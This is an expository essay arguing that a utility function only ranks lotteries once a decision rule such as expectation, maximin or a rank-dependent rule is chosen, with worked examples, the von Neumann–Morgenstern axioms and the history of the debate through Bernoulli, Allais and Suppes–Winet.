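# Why utility functions need a decision rule to have meaning

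## Utilities, probabilities and decision rules

Decision theory is the study of how people's choices should fit what they want and believe. One of its basic tools is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. If every option led to a single known outcome, the chooser could just take the option with the highest number. But many options have several possible outcomes. A new job may go well or badly, so it has several numbers, and the chooser needs a way to combine them before comparing the job with anything else.

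The usual way to combine utilities with probabilities is to average the utilities, weighting each by its probability. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, relies on this method. The averaging rule is separate from the utilities and probabilities, though people often speak as if it came with them. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the theory into three components: a utility function, a probability function, and an "aggregation norm" that ranks options by their average utility. Without the norm, the two functions leave many choices undetermined.

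### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome, or possible world, is a full description of how things might turn out in every respect the chooser cares about. Strictly speaking, the outcome of winning $50 is the chooser's total fortune after the win, or the whole resulting world if more than money is at stake, rather than the win itself. Writers usually leave out whatever the choice would not change. This does little harm as long as two results that differ in something the chooser cares about get separate descriptions.

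A lottery is an option that leads to several outcomes with stated probabilities. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the examples of a raffle ticket that yields a car with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, and a holiday with a 0.3 chance of grey weather and a 0.7 chance of sun. A sure thing also counts as a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1, so gambles and certainties can be ranked together. When nobody states the probabilities, the chooser needs a decision rule just as much but has to rely on degrees of belief, as when a cook wonders whether the next egg for the omelette is rotten.

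The example used throughout has three worlds, Worst, Middle and Best, with utilities 0, 40 and 100. Option S gives Middle for certain. Option G gives Worst or Best, each with probability one half.

### What the numbers carry

On the most cautious reading, the utilities 0, 40 and 100 give only an order of preference, with Best above Middle and Middle above Worst. Utilities read this way are ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who likes tea more than coffee and coffee more than milk could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for them, or equally 100, 0 and −8. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that people's choices support nothing more than such an order.

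Cardinal utilities also represent the relative size of differences. Read cardinally, the utilities in the example place Middle 40 per cent of the way up from Worst to Best. The zero and the unit are still conventions, as they are on everyday temperature scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as warm" is meaningless, but the gap between ten and twenty degrees Celsius equals the gap between twenty and thirty on either scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, is a positive affine transformation. For utilities, this means multiplying all of them by one positive number and adding one constant. Doubling the utilities in the example and adding 10 gives 10, 90 and 210, and Middle is still 40 per cent of the way up.

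Averages make sense only for cardinal numbers, as the economist Quiggin (2002) points out in *Expected utility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with an example. One lottery gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking of the lotteries. The same can happen with options S and G. If Middle is 60 instead of 40, the order of the worlds is unchanged, but S is now higher than the average for G.

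So the utilities 0, 40 and 100 need to be cardinal. It is harder to explain what could make Middle's utility 40 rather than 60 for a particular person, and the standard answer appeals to that person's choices between gambles. For now, we take the numbers as given.

### Three rules for the same numbers

A decision rule, or optimisation criterion, uses utilities and probabilities to rank options. The expectation rule ranks them by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. This average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50 for G and 40 for S, so the expectation rule ranks G above S.

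The worst-case rule, or maximin, ranks options by their worst possible outcome. G's worst outcome is Worst, at 0, and S's is Middle, at 40, so the rule picks S. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a "pessimist" who chooses this way. The pessimist uses only the order of the utilities, so the choice would still be S if Middle were at 1 or 99. The probabilities don't matter either, as long as G has some chance of giving Worst. If G gave Best with probability 0.999 and Worst with probability 0.001, the pessimist would still choose S.

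Rank-dependent rules can fall between these two. Such a rule transforms the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one before using it as a weight. Quiggin published the formal idea in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of it as a theory of rational choice in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. The calculation below applies a rank-dependent rule to G, with squaring as the transformation.

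1. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, and start with the utility of the worst, which the chooser is sure to reach. For G this is 0.
2. Measure the step up to the next outcome. From Worst to Best it is 100.
3. Find the probability of doing at least as well as that next outcome. It is ½.
4. Transform the probability. Squaring turns ½ into ¼.
5. Multiply the step by the transformed probability and add the result to the starting figure: 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25. If there are further outcomes, do the same for each further step.

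Option S has no steps to climb, so its value is simply 40, and S beats G by 40 to 25.

The value of any lottery with two outcomes is u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)], where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the transformation, which Buchak calls the risk function. It must map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and never fall as p rises. The formula becomes the expectation rule if r leaves every probability unchanged, and the worst-case rule if r turns every probability below 1 into 0.

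A chooser who squares the probability still believes that the coin gives Best an even chance. Squaring in effect gives Best a weight of ¼ and Worst a weight of ¾, but these weights express how much a chance of improvement matters to this chooser compared with what is certain. Buchak explicitly says that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire.

An example with more than two outcomes shows more clearly why the rule uses the probability of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), does very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6) and succeeds amazingly with probability 0.01 (utility 7). The table builds up the start-up's value one step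 at a time.

| Utility reached | Step up | Chance of at least this | Added under expectation | Added with the chance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

The start-up narrowly wins under the expectation rule, 4.01 to 4, but clearly loses when the chances are squared. Some other transformations favor the start-up. With square roots, it is worth 4.88, because small chances of something very good then count for more than their probability.

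The disagreement does not come from the choice of scale. On the rescaled utilities of 10, 90 and 210, G has an expectation of 110 and a rank-dependent value of 60, while S has a value of 90 under both rules, so expected utility still favors G and the rank-dependent rule still favors S. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, sets out the general result that a positive affine transformation of the utilities never changes how either rule ranks a pair of gambles.

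### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for saying that utilities need a decision rule is short.

1. Choice under uncertainty requires a ranking of lotteries.
2. A utility function ranks only outcomes.
3. Different decision rules extend the same utilities, with the same probabilities, to different rankings of lotteries.
4. So the utilities alone do not settle such choices.

The first premise needs little defence, since options under uncertainty are lotteries. The second depends on the meaning of "utility function", which varies. Osborne and Rubinstein use the term for a function on lotteries and call the function that assigns numbers to prizes a Bernoulli function. A function on lotteries ranks lotteries, but only because whoever built it had already chosen a way to combine the numbers for the prizes. In the sense at issue here, a utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes.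 Reading it cardinally does not change this, because Middle's position 40 per cent of the way from Worst to Best is still a fact about three outcomes.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which S and G are enough to establish. They are not an isolated case, since Osborne and Rubinstein remark that preferences over lotteries can take an unlimited number of forms. One of their examples is a person who sorts the prizes into good and bad and cares only about the total probability of getting a good one. If Middle and Best both count as good, that person takes S. Milnor had already compared several rival rules axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Buchak argues that two people could put the same value on every sum of money and hold the same beliefs about the odds, yet one might go for the long shot while the other took the moderate prize that was nearly certain. Asking them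 again about their values and beliefs would not reveal the difference.

It is easy to assume a decision rule without noticing. Arbital's *Utility function*, an article in an online reference work, assigns utilities of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. It then predicts that an agent will prefer vanilla for certain to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, and will prefer a 70 per cent chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain. This is correct if the agent maximises expected utility, because the expected utilities of the three options are 5, 4 and 5.6. If the agent instead weights each utility by the square of its probability, the options are worth 5, 2 and 3.92, and vanilla for certain ranks first. The prediction therefore depends on both the utilities and a decision rule that the article's opening definition leaves out.

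Utilities and probabilities still settle some choices under a wide range of decision rules. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of utility, and a higher probability for some level. Easwaran shows that the expectation rule always ranks the dominating lottery higher, and so does any rank-dependent rule whose risk function rises all the way from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule does not always do so. It ranks G no higher than an even chance of Worst or Middle, since both could end in Worst. S and G are hard to rank because neither dominates the other. G has a better chance of reaching 100, but S has a better chance of reaching 40.

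The argument also doesn't show that all decision rules are equally good. Buchak grants that, under standard theory, everyone ought to go by the average when weighing a certain good against a possible greater one. Premises 1 to 4 are neutral on whether rationality requires this.

A rule for scoring lotteries is also not enough, because we must first determine which lottery each act amounts to. The forum essay *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats this as a separate question with competing answers. Some theorists assign probabilities to an act's outcomes by what the act would cause, others by what it would be evidence for, and the two methods can give different probabilities for the same act. For S and G, the probabilities are given, so only the scoring is in dispute.

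All this takes the utilities 0, 40 and 100 for granted, but decision theorists disagree about what gives such numbers their meaning. One view, which *Pinpointing Utility* states bluntly, is that utilities are just the numbers whose averages match a person's preferences between lotteries, so anyone who prefers S to G must place Middle above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A second view is that utilities measure how good or desirable an outcome is before any gamble comes up, so a person can place Middle at exactly 40 and still take S. The third view is that utilities, beliefs and the decision rule belong to a single interpretation of a person's preferences, so a preference for S over G is evidence about the whole combination rather than about Middle's utility alone.

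## The view that the expectation rule defines utility

If the expectation rule defines utility, then Middle's 40 is a record of how someone chooses between gambles. The person has preferences between gambles, and if those preferences are orderly enough, there are numbers whose averages reproduce them. Middle's 40 is one of those numbers, not a value the person put on Middle before applying the expectation rule. Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published the theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). A plainer name is gamble-based utility.

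The view should appeal to anyone who shares the ordinalists' suspicion of numerical utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derived cardinal utilities using only preferences, including preferences between lotteries. The economist William Baumol called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", a phrase that Fishburn (1988) repeats with approval in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*.

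### The axioms

Three axioms define exactly what "orderly enough" means in Fishburn's version, which differs slightly from the original. A, B and C stand for any lotteries, including sure things.

- **Order.** The chooser's comparisons hang together. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and anyone indifferent between A and B and between B and C is indifferent between A and C.
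- **Independence.** If the chooser prefers A to B, then they also prefer a chance p of A, otherwise C, to the same chance p of B, otherwise C. This holds for every C and every p above 0.
- **Continuity.** If the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

The expectation rule depends mainly on the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers G, an even gamble on Best or Worst, to S, which gives Middle for certain. Now suppose a coin is tossed first. On tails the person gets Worst whatever they picked, and on heads they get the option they picked. Independence requires them to still pick G. The usual defence, as Fishburn presents it, is that tails gives the same result either way, so the choice should depend only on their preference between G and S. The argument assumes that the person cares only about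 the overall probabilities, so that G after the coin toss is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of Best. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists that assumption as a separate axiom, Reduction. Most theories that depart from expected utility reject or weaken independence.

Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in preference. The pessimist who judges options by their worst outcome violates it by ranking Middle above every mixture of Best and Worst. Fishburn thinks continuity has some common sense behind it, but he calls it more a concession to the real number system than an intuitive part of rationality.

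Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function that represents them by the expectation rule, meaning that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its average utility is higher. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation. They derived the rule from conditions on preference that don't refer to utilities or averages, whereas Daniel Bernoulli had adopted it at the outset when he proposed averaging subjective values in 1738.

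### How Middle gets its 40

The theorem comes with a method for finding the numbers.

1. Pick two outcomes that the chooser ranks differently, and give them any two numbers in the right order. Here Worst gets 0 and Best gets 100.
2. Offer the chooser Middle for certain, or a lottery that gives Best with probability p and otherwise Worst. When p is close to 1 the chooser takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 the chooser takes Middle.
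3. Adjust p until the chooser is indifferent. The axioms guarantee that exactly one value of p does this. Suppose it is 0.4.
4. Work out the lottery's average utility, which is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40. Since the chooser is indifferent, Middle must have the same utility, so Middle gets 40.

The method also assigns utilities to outcomes better than Best or worse than Worst. If the chooser is indifferent between Best for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of a better world and a 20 per cent chance of Worst, the better world's utility is 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125. For a world worse than Worst, we find the lottery between that world and Best that the chooser considers exactly as good as Worst. If that lottery gives a 20 per cent chance of Best, the bad world's utility is −25, since 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−25) = 0.

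So far this only places single outcomes on a scale. An example shows why averages should then work for every lottery. Suppose a lottery gives Worst with probability 0.3, Middle with probability 0.5 and Best with probability 0.2, and the chooser regards Middle as being as good as a 40 per cent chance of Best and a 60 per cent chance of Worst. The three axioms imply a version of independence for indifference, so replacing Middle with that gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The total chance of Best is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the rest is Worst. The chooser must therefore be indifferent between the original lottery and Middle for certain. The lottery's average utility, 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, is also the utility of Middle.

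The same substitution works for any lottery between Worst and Best, and turns the lottery into a single chance of Best equal to its average utility divided by 100. Choosers who obey the axioms prefer a larger chance of Best to a smaller one, so they rank lotteries by average utility.

Uniqueness follows from the same indifference. Suppose someone proposes different numbers, with Worst at 10 and Best at 210, and claims that their averages also match the chooser's preferences. The chooser is still indifferent between Middle and a 40 per cent chance of Best, so Middle has to be 0.4 × 210 + 0.6 × 10 = 90. Choosing two of the numbers fixes the rest, and the new numbers are the old ones doubled, plus 10. Fishburn proves the general result in this way, outcome by outcome. He also points out that it requires a wide range of lotteries. If S and G were the only options, any number between 0 and 50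 for Middle would fit a preference for G.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that the method just applies the expectation rule backwards, from choices to utilities, and that this is not unusual. It may look circular, since the rule is supposed to take utilities as inputs, but anyone who measures a quantity they cannot observe directly has to assume some connection between it and something they can observe. The procedure gives no number for Middle if someone ranks it between Worst and Best yet prefers it to every lottery between them. So a person does not automatically have gamble-based utilities, and the claim that people *ought* to rank lotteries by expected utility becomes the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

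Von Neumann and Morgenstern were open about how little they meant by "utility". In a passage quoted in *Pinpointing Utility*, they said they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### What a utility difference asserts

The gap from Worst to Middle is 40 and the gap from Middle to Best is 60. It is natural to hear this as a claim about how much better off the person would be after each move. If the expectation rule defines utility, the comparison of gaps asserts only that the person prefers G to S. The algebra is short:

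u(Best) − u(Middle) > u(Middle) − u(Worst)

holds exactly when

½ u(Best) + ½ u(Worst) > u(Middle).

If the gaps were equal, the person would be indifferent between Middle and the even gamble. Fishburn gives the example of the sum of money whose utility is halfway between those of $0 and $100. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, it is the sum that the person would be as happy to have for certain as an even chance of $0 or $100. On an older approach, it is the sum that the person prefers to $0 as strongly as they prefer $100 to it. The two sums may differ.

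Similarly, for four different outcomes, saying that the gap from A up to B is larger than the gap from C up to D means that the person prefers an even gamble between B and C to an even gamble between A and D.

*Pinpointing Utility* permits only averaging utilities and comparing the results. It calls any other use a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. For example, assigning equal utility to each further year of life commits a person to accepting a gamble that doubles their remaining lifespan with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills them. Someone who would refuse the gamble should not assign the utilities that way. According to the essay, even very good arguments for valuing each year equally have no bearing on the utility function if they are unrelated to risk.

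According to the essay, utilities defined this way are still useful, even if gambles are both the only evidence for them and the only use for them, because some choices between gambles constrain others. Suppose someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun instead of the expected rain. It follows that they should be indifferent between a certain sunny day and a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale, because 500 × 0.3 = 150. They may never have thought about that trade, but if they reject it, they have to revise one of the other two preferences or give up the axioms.

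### The same number under another rule

The calibration depends on the fourth step, where the expectation rule converts an indifference into a number. With a different rule, the same number corresponds to a different indifference. For someone who squares probabilities, a gamble that gives Best with probability p and Worst otherwise is worth p² × 100. If Middle is at 40, this person is indifferent between Middle and the gamble when p² = 0.4, so p is about 0.63 rather than the 0.4 given by the expectation rule. This is why they turn down G.

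The conversion also works in reverse, from preferences to numbers. Suppose we know only that a person is indifferent between Middle and a 40 per cent chance of Best. The last column of the table gives the number we would infer for Middle under each rule.

| Rule | Chance of Best that matches Middle at 40 | Middle's utility if the matching chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 40% | 40 |
| Squared probability | 63% | 16 |
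| Square root of probability | 16% | 63 |
| Worst case | None | No such indifference |

We therefore cannot tell from a utility of 40 alone which gambles a person should take. The number could belong to a bold chooser or a cautious one.

### Equivalent pairs

There is a more general result behind the table. Start with any utility function and any decision rule that gives each lottery a value based on its utilities and probabilities. Now relabel the utilities with any increasing function f, so that an outcome that had utility u gets the label f(u). Then change the rule to match:

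1. Undo f on each label, which recovers the original utilities.
2. Apply the original rule to them.

The new rule assigns every lottery the same value as the old rule, so the two rules rank all lotteries in the same order. The old pair of utility function and rule is therefore equivalent to the new pair.

For example, taking square roots turns 0, 40 and 100 into 0, 6.32 and 10, which keeps the three worlds in the same order. To undo the relabelling, the new rule squares the labels before averaging. Taking the square root of that average puts it back on the scale of the new labels without changing any ranking, and gives the root-mean-square rule.

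| Utilities | Rule | S | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 100 | Expectation | 40 | 50 | G |
| 0, 6.32, 10 | Expectation | 6.32 | 5 | S |
| 0, 6.32, 10 | Root-mean-square | 6.32 | 7.07 | G |

The first and third rows are equivalent pairs because they give the same preferences over all lotteries. The second row combines the third row's utilities with the first row's rule, so it describes a person with different preferences.

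Bernoulli held that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, and proposed that the value of wealth grows as its logarithm. Fishburn illustrates this with a wager that gives an equal chance of gaining $21,000 or losing $20,000. The average gain is $500, yet many people would refuse. For someone with $100,000, the wager leads to either $121,000 or $80,000. The average of the logarithms of those amounts is lower than the logarithm of $100,000, so a person following Bernoulli's rule would refuse.

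Another theorist could describe this person without logarithms, by saying that each dollar counts the same but the person ranks gambles by their geometric mean. For an even gamble, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two fortunes. Here it is about $98,387, which is less than $100,000, so the person again refuses. The two descriptions agree because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. Both imply that the wager becomes worth taking when the person's wealth passes $420,000, and they agree about all other gambles too, as long as none can leave the person with nothing.

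No choice between wagers could support one description over the other, although they seem to explain the person's caution differently. The first says that money has diminishing value for the person, while the second says that its value is constant and the caution comes from how the person treats risk. Those who think that the expectation rule defines utility conclude that there is nothing further to find out. On this view, describing people by their utilities *under the expectation rule* is a convention, like measuring temperature by the expansion of mercury. It is useful because it picks out a single utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, for anyone who obeys the axioms.

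The puzzle that prompted Bernoulli's work allows the same choice of descriptions. In the St. Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player gets $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Every possible length of game adds $1 to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite, but most people would sell a ticket for a small sum. Gabriel Cramer had suggested in 1728 that the player averages the square roots of the payoffs, which gives a selling price a little under $6. Cramer presented this as a claim about the usefulness of money. The same choices would also fit a description in which money's usefulness is proportional to its amount, and people average the square roots of the payoffs and then square the result.

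### A representation for every preference

If there are no restrictions on the decision rule, a theorist can explain any preferences by changing it. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern (2004) define a generalised expected utility in which beliefs and utilities need not be numbers. Two other operations replace multiplication and addition, subject to a few mild conditions, such as that the order of "adding" makes no difference. They prove that every preference relation on acts can be represented this way, even one that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

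The proof is simple, and S and G are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a coin flip determines the outcome of G, with Best on heads and Worst on tails.

1. Let each outcome be its own utility, and let each event be its own degree of belief.
2. To "multiply" an event by an outcome, pair them. For G this gives heads–Best and tails–Worst.
3. To "add" the results, collect the pairs in a list. The generalised expected utility of G is then the list "heads–Best, tails–Worst", which is a complete description of G. For S it is "heads–Middle, tails–Middle".
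4. Rank the lists in whatever way the person ranks the acts.

The rule reproduces the person's preferences because the last step copies them into it. The person only has to treat two acts alike if both have the same outcome in every circumstance. Chu and Halpern mention someone with a red umbrella and a blue one. If the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry, the theory can represent a preference for the red umbrella only if the descriptions of those outcomes also include the umbrella's color.

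A theory that fits every possible preference does not predict or recommend anything. Chu and Halpern anticipate this objection and call the generality "a feature, not a bug", since they want a common framework for studying decision rules rather than one more rule. As they add restrictions, the theory starts to rule out some preferences. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to cases without given probabilities, using a set of postulates about preference. Chu and Halpern show how each postulate they consider corresponds to a condition on the generalised utilities, beliefs and operations.

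Their theorem also lacks a uniqueness clause. If someone's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, ordinary expectation with ordinary probabilities yields essentially one utility function. If other operations are allowed, the same preferences have other representations too, and the person's behavior provides no basis for choosing among them. This supports the claim that utilities have definite values only after a rule has been chosen.

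In another of their results, only the utility function varies instead. For any given set of acts, they can fix the operations and the beliefs in advance and still represent every possible preference relation. This works because their utilities can be far more complicated than real numbers. It is impossible with real numbers and ordinary averages.

### What the order settles without a rule

Utilities have some content even without a decision rule, because they rank the outcomes. The labels 0, 40 and 100 and the labels 0, 6.32 and 10 both put Best above Middle and Middle above Worst, and a person needs only this ranking to choose between sure things.

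The order also settles some choices between lotteries. Let H be a lottery that gives Worst with probability 0.2, Middle with probability 0.3 and Best with probability 0.5. H and G have the same chance of giving Best, but H has a 0.8 chance of giving at least Middle, while G has only a 0.5 chance. H therefore stochastically dominates G in the sense already defined, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance.

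The proof that the expectation rule must favor H uses the step-by-step calculation from the rank-dependent rule, without transforming any probabilities. Both calculations start from the lowest outcome that either lottery could give, so every step up is positive. A dominating lottery has at least as high a probability of reaching each step, and a higher probability of reaching at least one, so its total must be larger. An increasing relabelling can change the sizes of the steps but keeps them positive, so the dominating lottery still has the larger total. The expectation is 62 for H and 50 for G on the original utilities, and 6.90 for H and 5 for G on their square roots.

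When neither lottery dominates the other, as with S and G, the order of the outcomes doesn't determine which lottery the expectation rule ranks higher. Each lottery is more likely than the other to reach some level, and it ranks higher if the labels put nearly all the distance between that level and the one below it.

A defender of the view could reply that "take the higher number" and "prefer the better chance of a better outcome" are decision rules too. They are, but they are much weaker than the expectation rule and use only the order of the utilities. The spacing of the utilities, including Middle's position at 40 rather than 60, needs a fuller rule.

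### What the expectation rule cannot imitate

Equivalent pairs exist because the utilities and the rule can change together. If the rule must remain expectation, changing the utilities alone is often not enough to imitate another rule.

Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 40 and 100 to Worst, Middle and Best, and squares probabilities. An observer who insists on the expectation rule might hope to describe this person by changing the utility of Middle. The person is indifferent between Middle and a lottery that gives a 63.2 per cent chance of Best and otherwise Worst, so the observer has to set Middle at 63.2. With that value, the expectation rule correctly predicts how the person will choose between any two lotteries that each combine Worst with one other outcome.

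The person now chooses between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of Middle or Best, and the second gives an 80 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Worst. The observer calculates ½ × 63.2 + ½ × 100 = 81.6 for the first and 80 for the second, and predicts the first. The person calculates 40 + ¼ × 60 = 55 for the first and 0.64 × 100 = 64 for the second, and takes the second. The observer cannot fix this by choosing another number for Middle, because the earlier indifference left no alternative to 63.2. Squaring probabilities violates independence, and no set of expected utilities can reproduce preferences that violate it. The worst-case rule is even harder to imitate, because the observer cannot find a first number for Middle.

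The expectation rule has content even if utilities only summarize choices, because a few choices fix the numbers and later choices can show that no such numbers exist. On this view, people who reliably square their probabilities have no utility function, although they have definite preferences and may be able to explain them. That is awkward if many sensible people are like this. *Pinpointing Utility* concedes that people do not currently have consistent preferences. It treats the wish to satisfy the axioms as one more intuition, which they might have to give up if it causes too much trouble.

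### The warnings of the 1950s

Many economists misunderstood the theory when it appeared, and Fishburn estimates that it took about a decade to correct the misunderstanding. One cause was the word "utility", which had long suggested a measure of psychic satisfaction. Several writers wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had picked another term. The two also added to the confusion by treating lotteries between which a person is indifferent as a single object without warning the reader, and by not publishing their proof until the second edition in 1947. Paul Samuelson in 1950 and Baumol in 1951 condemned the theory because its cardinal numbers seemed to take economics back to the time before Pareto, according to *The Early Debates*, a history of the dispute. Baumol later helped to explain the theory.

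Some of the theory's supporters also wanted to exclude the old meaning of utility. Quiggin quotes Savage's 1954 warning against confusing the new utility function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Kenneth Arrow had already called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept" in 1951. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit a 1954 article by Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the utility function. Fishburn assigns credit differently, and his list of helpful expositors includes R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who published *Games and Decisions* in 1957. Misleading statements continued to appear, which Fishburn (1989) gives as one reason for writing *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*.

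Utilities depend partly on a person's willingness to take chances, so it is a mistake to read them as amounts of satisfaction. Two people might feel exactly the same about Worst, Middle and Best, but one might be more cautious. The bolder person is indifferent between Middle and a 40 per cent chance of Best, while the cautious person is indifferent only when the chance is 60 per cent. Their utilities for Middle are then 40 and 60. Reading these as levels of satisfaction would lead to the false conclusion that the cautious person enjoys Middle more.

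Another mistake is to treat the numbers as the person's reason for choosing. If utilities come from preferences, saying that someone prefers G to S *because* G's expected utility is 50 and S's is 40 explains nothing, since the preference is part of what makes those figures correct. An observer can still use the figures to predict choices the person has not yet made, as with the sandwich and the whale. The theory does not include the person's actual reasons, such as finding Middle dull or not minding Worst very much.

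These warnings did not settle how people may use the numbers. Quiggin reports an objection from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who pointed out that game theory also uses gamble-based utilities as a unit of exchange between players. Wakker thought this was as disputable as using them to judge welfare or any other choice made under certainty. Moscati (2023) acknowledges in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that there is also still no agreement about whether utility functions correspond to anything in people's minds. If they do, there may be evidence about Middle's place between Worst and Best that does not come from gambles.

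## The view that utility measures value before any gamble

If utilities correspond to something in people's minds, gambles may reveal them without defining them. On this view, Middle is better than Worst by some amount for a given person, even if nobody has ever gambled, and a decision rule uses amounts that already exist. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the intuition with money, whose declining value to people who already have plenty "has nothing to do with risk". Someone could value each extra pound less than the last and still love gambling, or value every pound equally and still avoid risk.

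Numbers that measure such amounts make up a value function, written v here to distinguish it from gamble-based utility, u.

### Bernoulli and Allais

Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of the 1738 paper, imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that gives even chances of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thinks the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish to turn it down at that price. The same sum matters more to a pauper. To say how much more, Bernoulli reasons in two steps:

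1. A tiny gain dx adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth x that the person already has, so dy = b dx/x, where b is a constant.
2. Adding up the tiny gains from a starting fortune a gives y = b log(x/a).

Neither step involves chance. Bernoulli supports the first by comparing two people, one with a fortune of 100,000 ducats and the other with 100,000 half-ducats, each earning 5 per cent a year. A ducat means to the richer person what a half-ducat means to the poorer one, so a gain of one ducat gives the poorer person twice as much utility. Bernoulli admits exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom.

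Bernoulli uses averaging only when he applies the curve to gambles. Caius, a Petersburg merchant, has bought goods in Amsterdam that would sell for 10,000 rubles at home. Five in every hundred ships sink on the way, and insurance costs 800 rubles. Bernoulli averages the logarithms of Caius's possible fortunes and finds that Caius should insure if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. Bernoulli can advise Caius even if Caius has no settled feelings about this gamble, because he bases the advice on what money is worth to Caius and the averaging rule. A theorist who takes utilities from gambles would first have to ask Caius about other gambles.

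Like Bernoulli, the French economist Maurice Allais believed that outcomes have amounts of value, but he rejected Bernoulli's rule of choosing the option with the highest average. He treated cardinal utility as a psychological quantity, like the strength of a sensation, and estimated it by asking people what gain they would find twice as satisfying as a smaller one. He fitted one formula to data from 19 people in 1952 and eight in 1975, which are small samples for a psychological law. Allais thought that a reasonable person could consider how the possible utilities spread around their average as well as the average itself. He and Bernoulli could therefore agree that someone values Worst, Middle and Best at 0, 40 and 100, but disagree about whether to choose S or G. Bernoulli would recommend G, because its average is 50. Allais could defend choosing S, because G's two possible results are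 each 50 points from that average.

### Comparing steps

If someone values Worst at 0, Middle at 40 and Best at 100, the step from Worst to Middle is smaller than the step from Middle to Best. Pareto noticed that people can sometimes compare such steps, but thought their comparisons too imprecise for science. According to Baccelli and Mongin's *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016), the economist Oskar Lange tried to derive a cardinal scale from Pareto's remark in 1934. Lange's proof was faulty, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936. Ragnar Frisch had already formalised such comparisons in 1926, and Caldini's *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) gives a modern definition equivalent to Frisch's.

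The philosopher Patrick Suppes and his co-author Muriel Winet set out a full list of conditions. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, use eleven axioms, of which these do most of the work:

- **Order.** The person can compare any two steps, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Midpoints.** Between any two outcomes there is one that divides the step between them into equal halves.
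- **Adding.** Suppose A, B and C are in order, and so are D, E and F. If the step from A to B is no larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is no larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C is no larger than the step from D to F.
- **No infinite steps.** However small one step is, a finite number of equal steps no larger than it will cover any bigger step.

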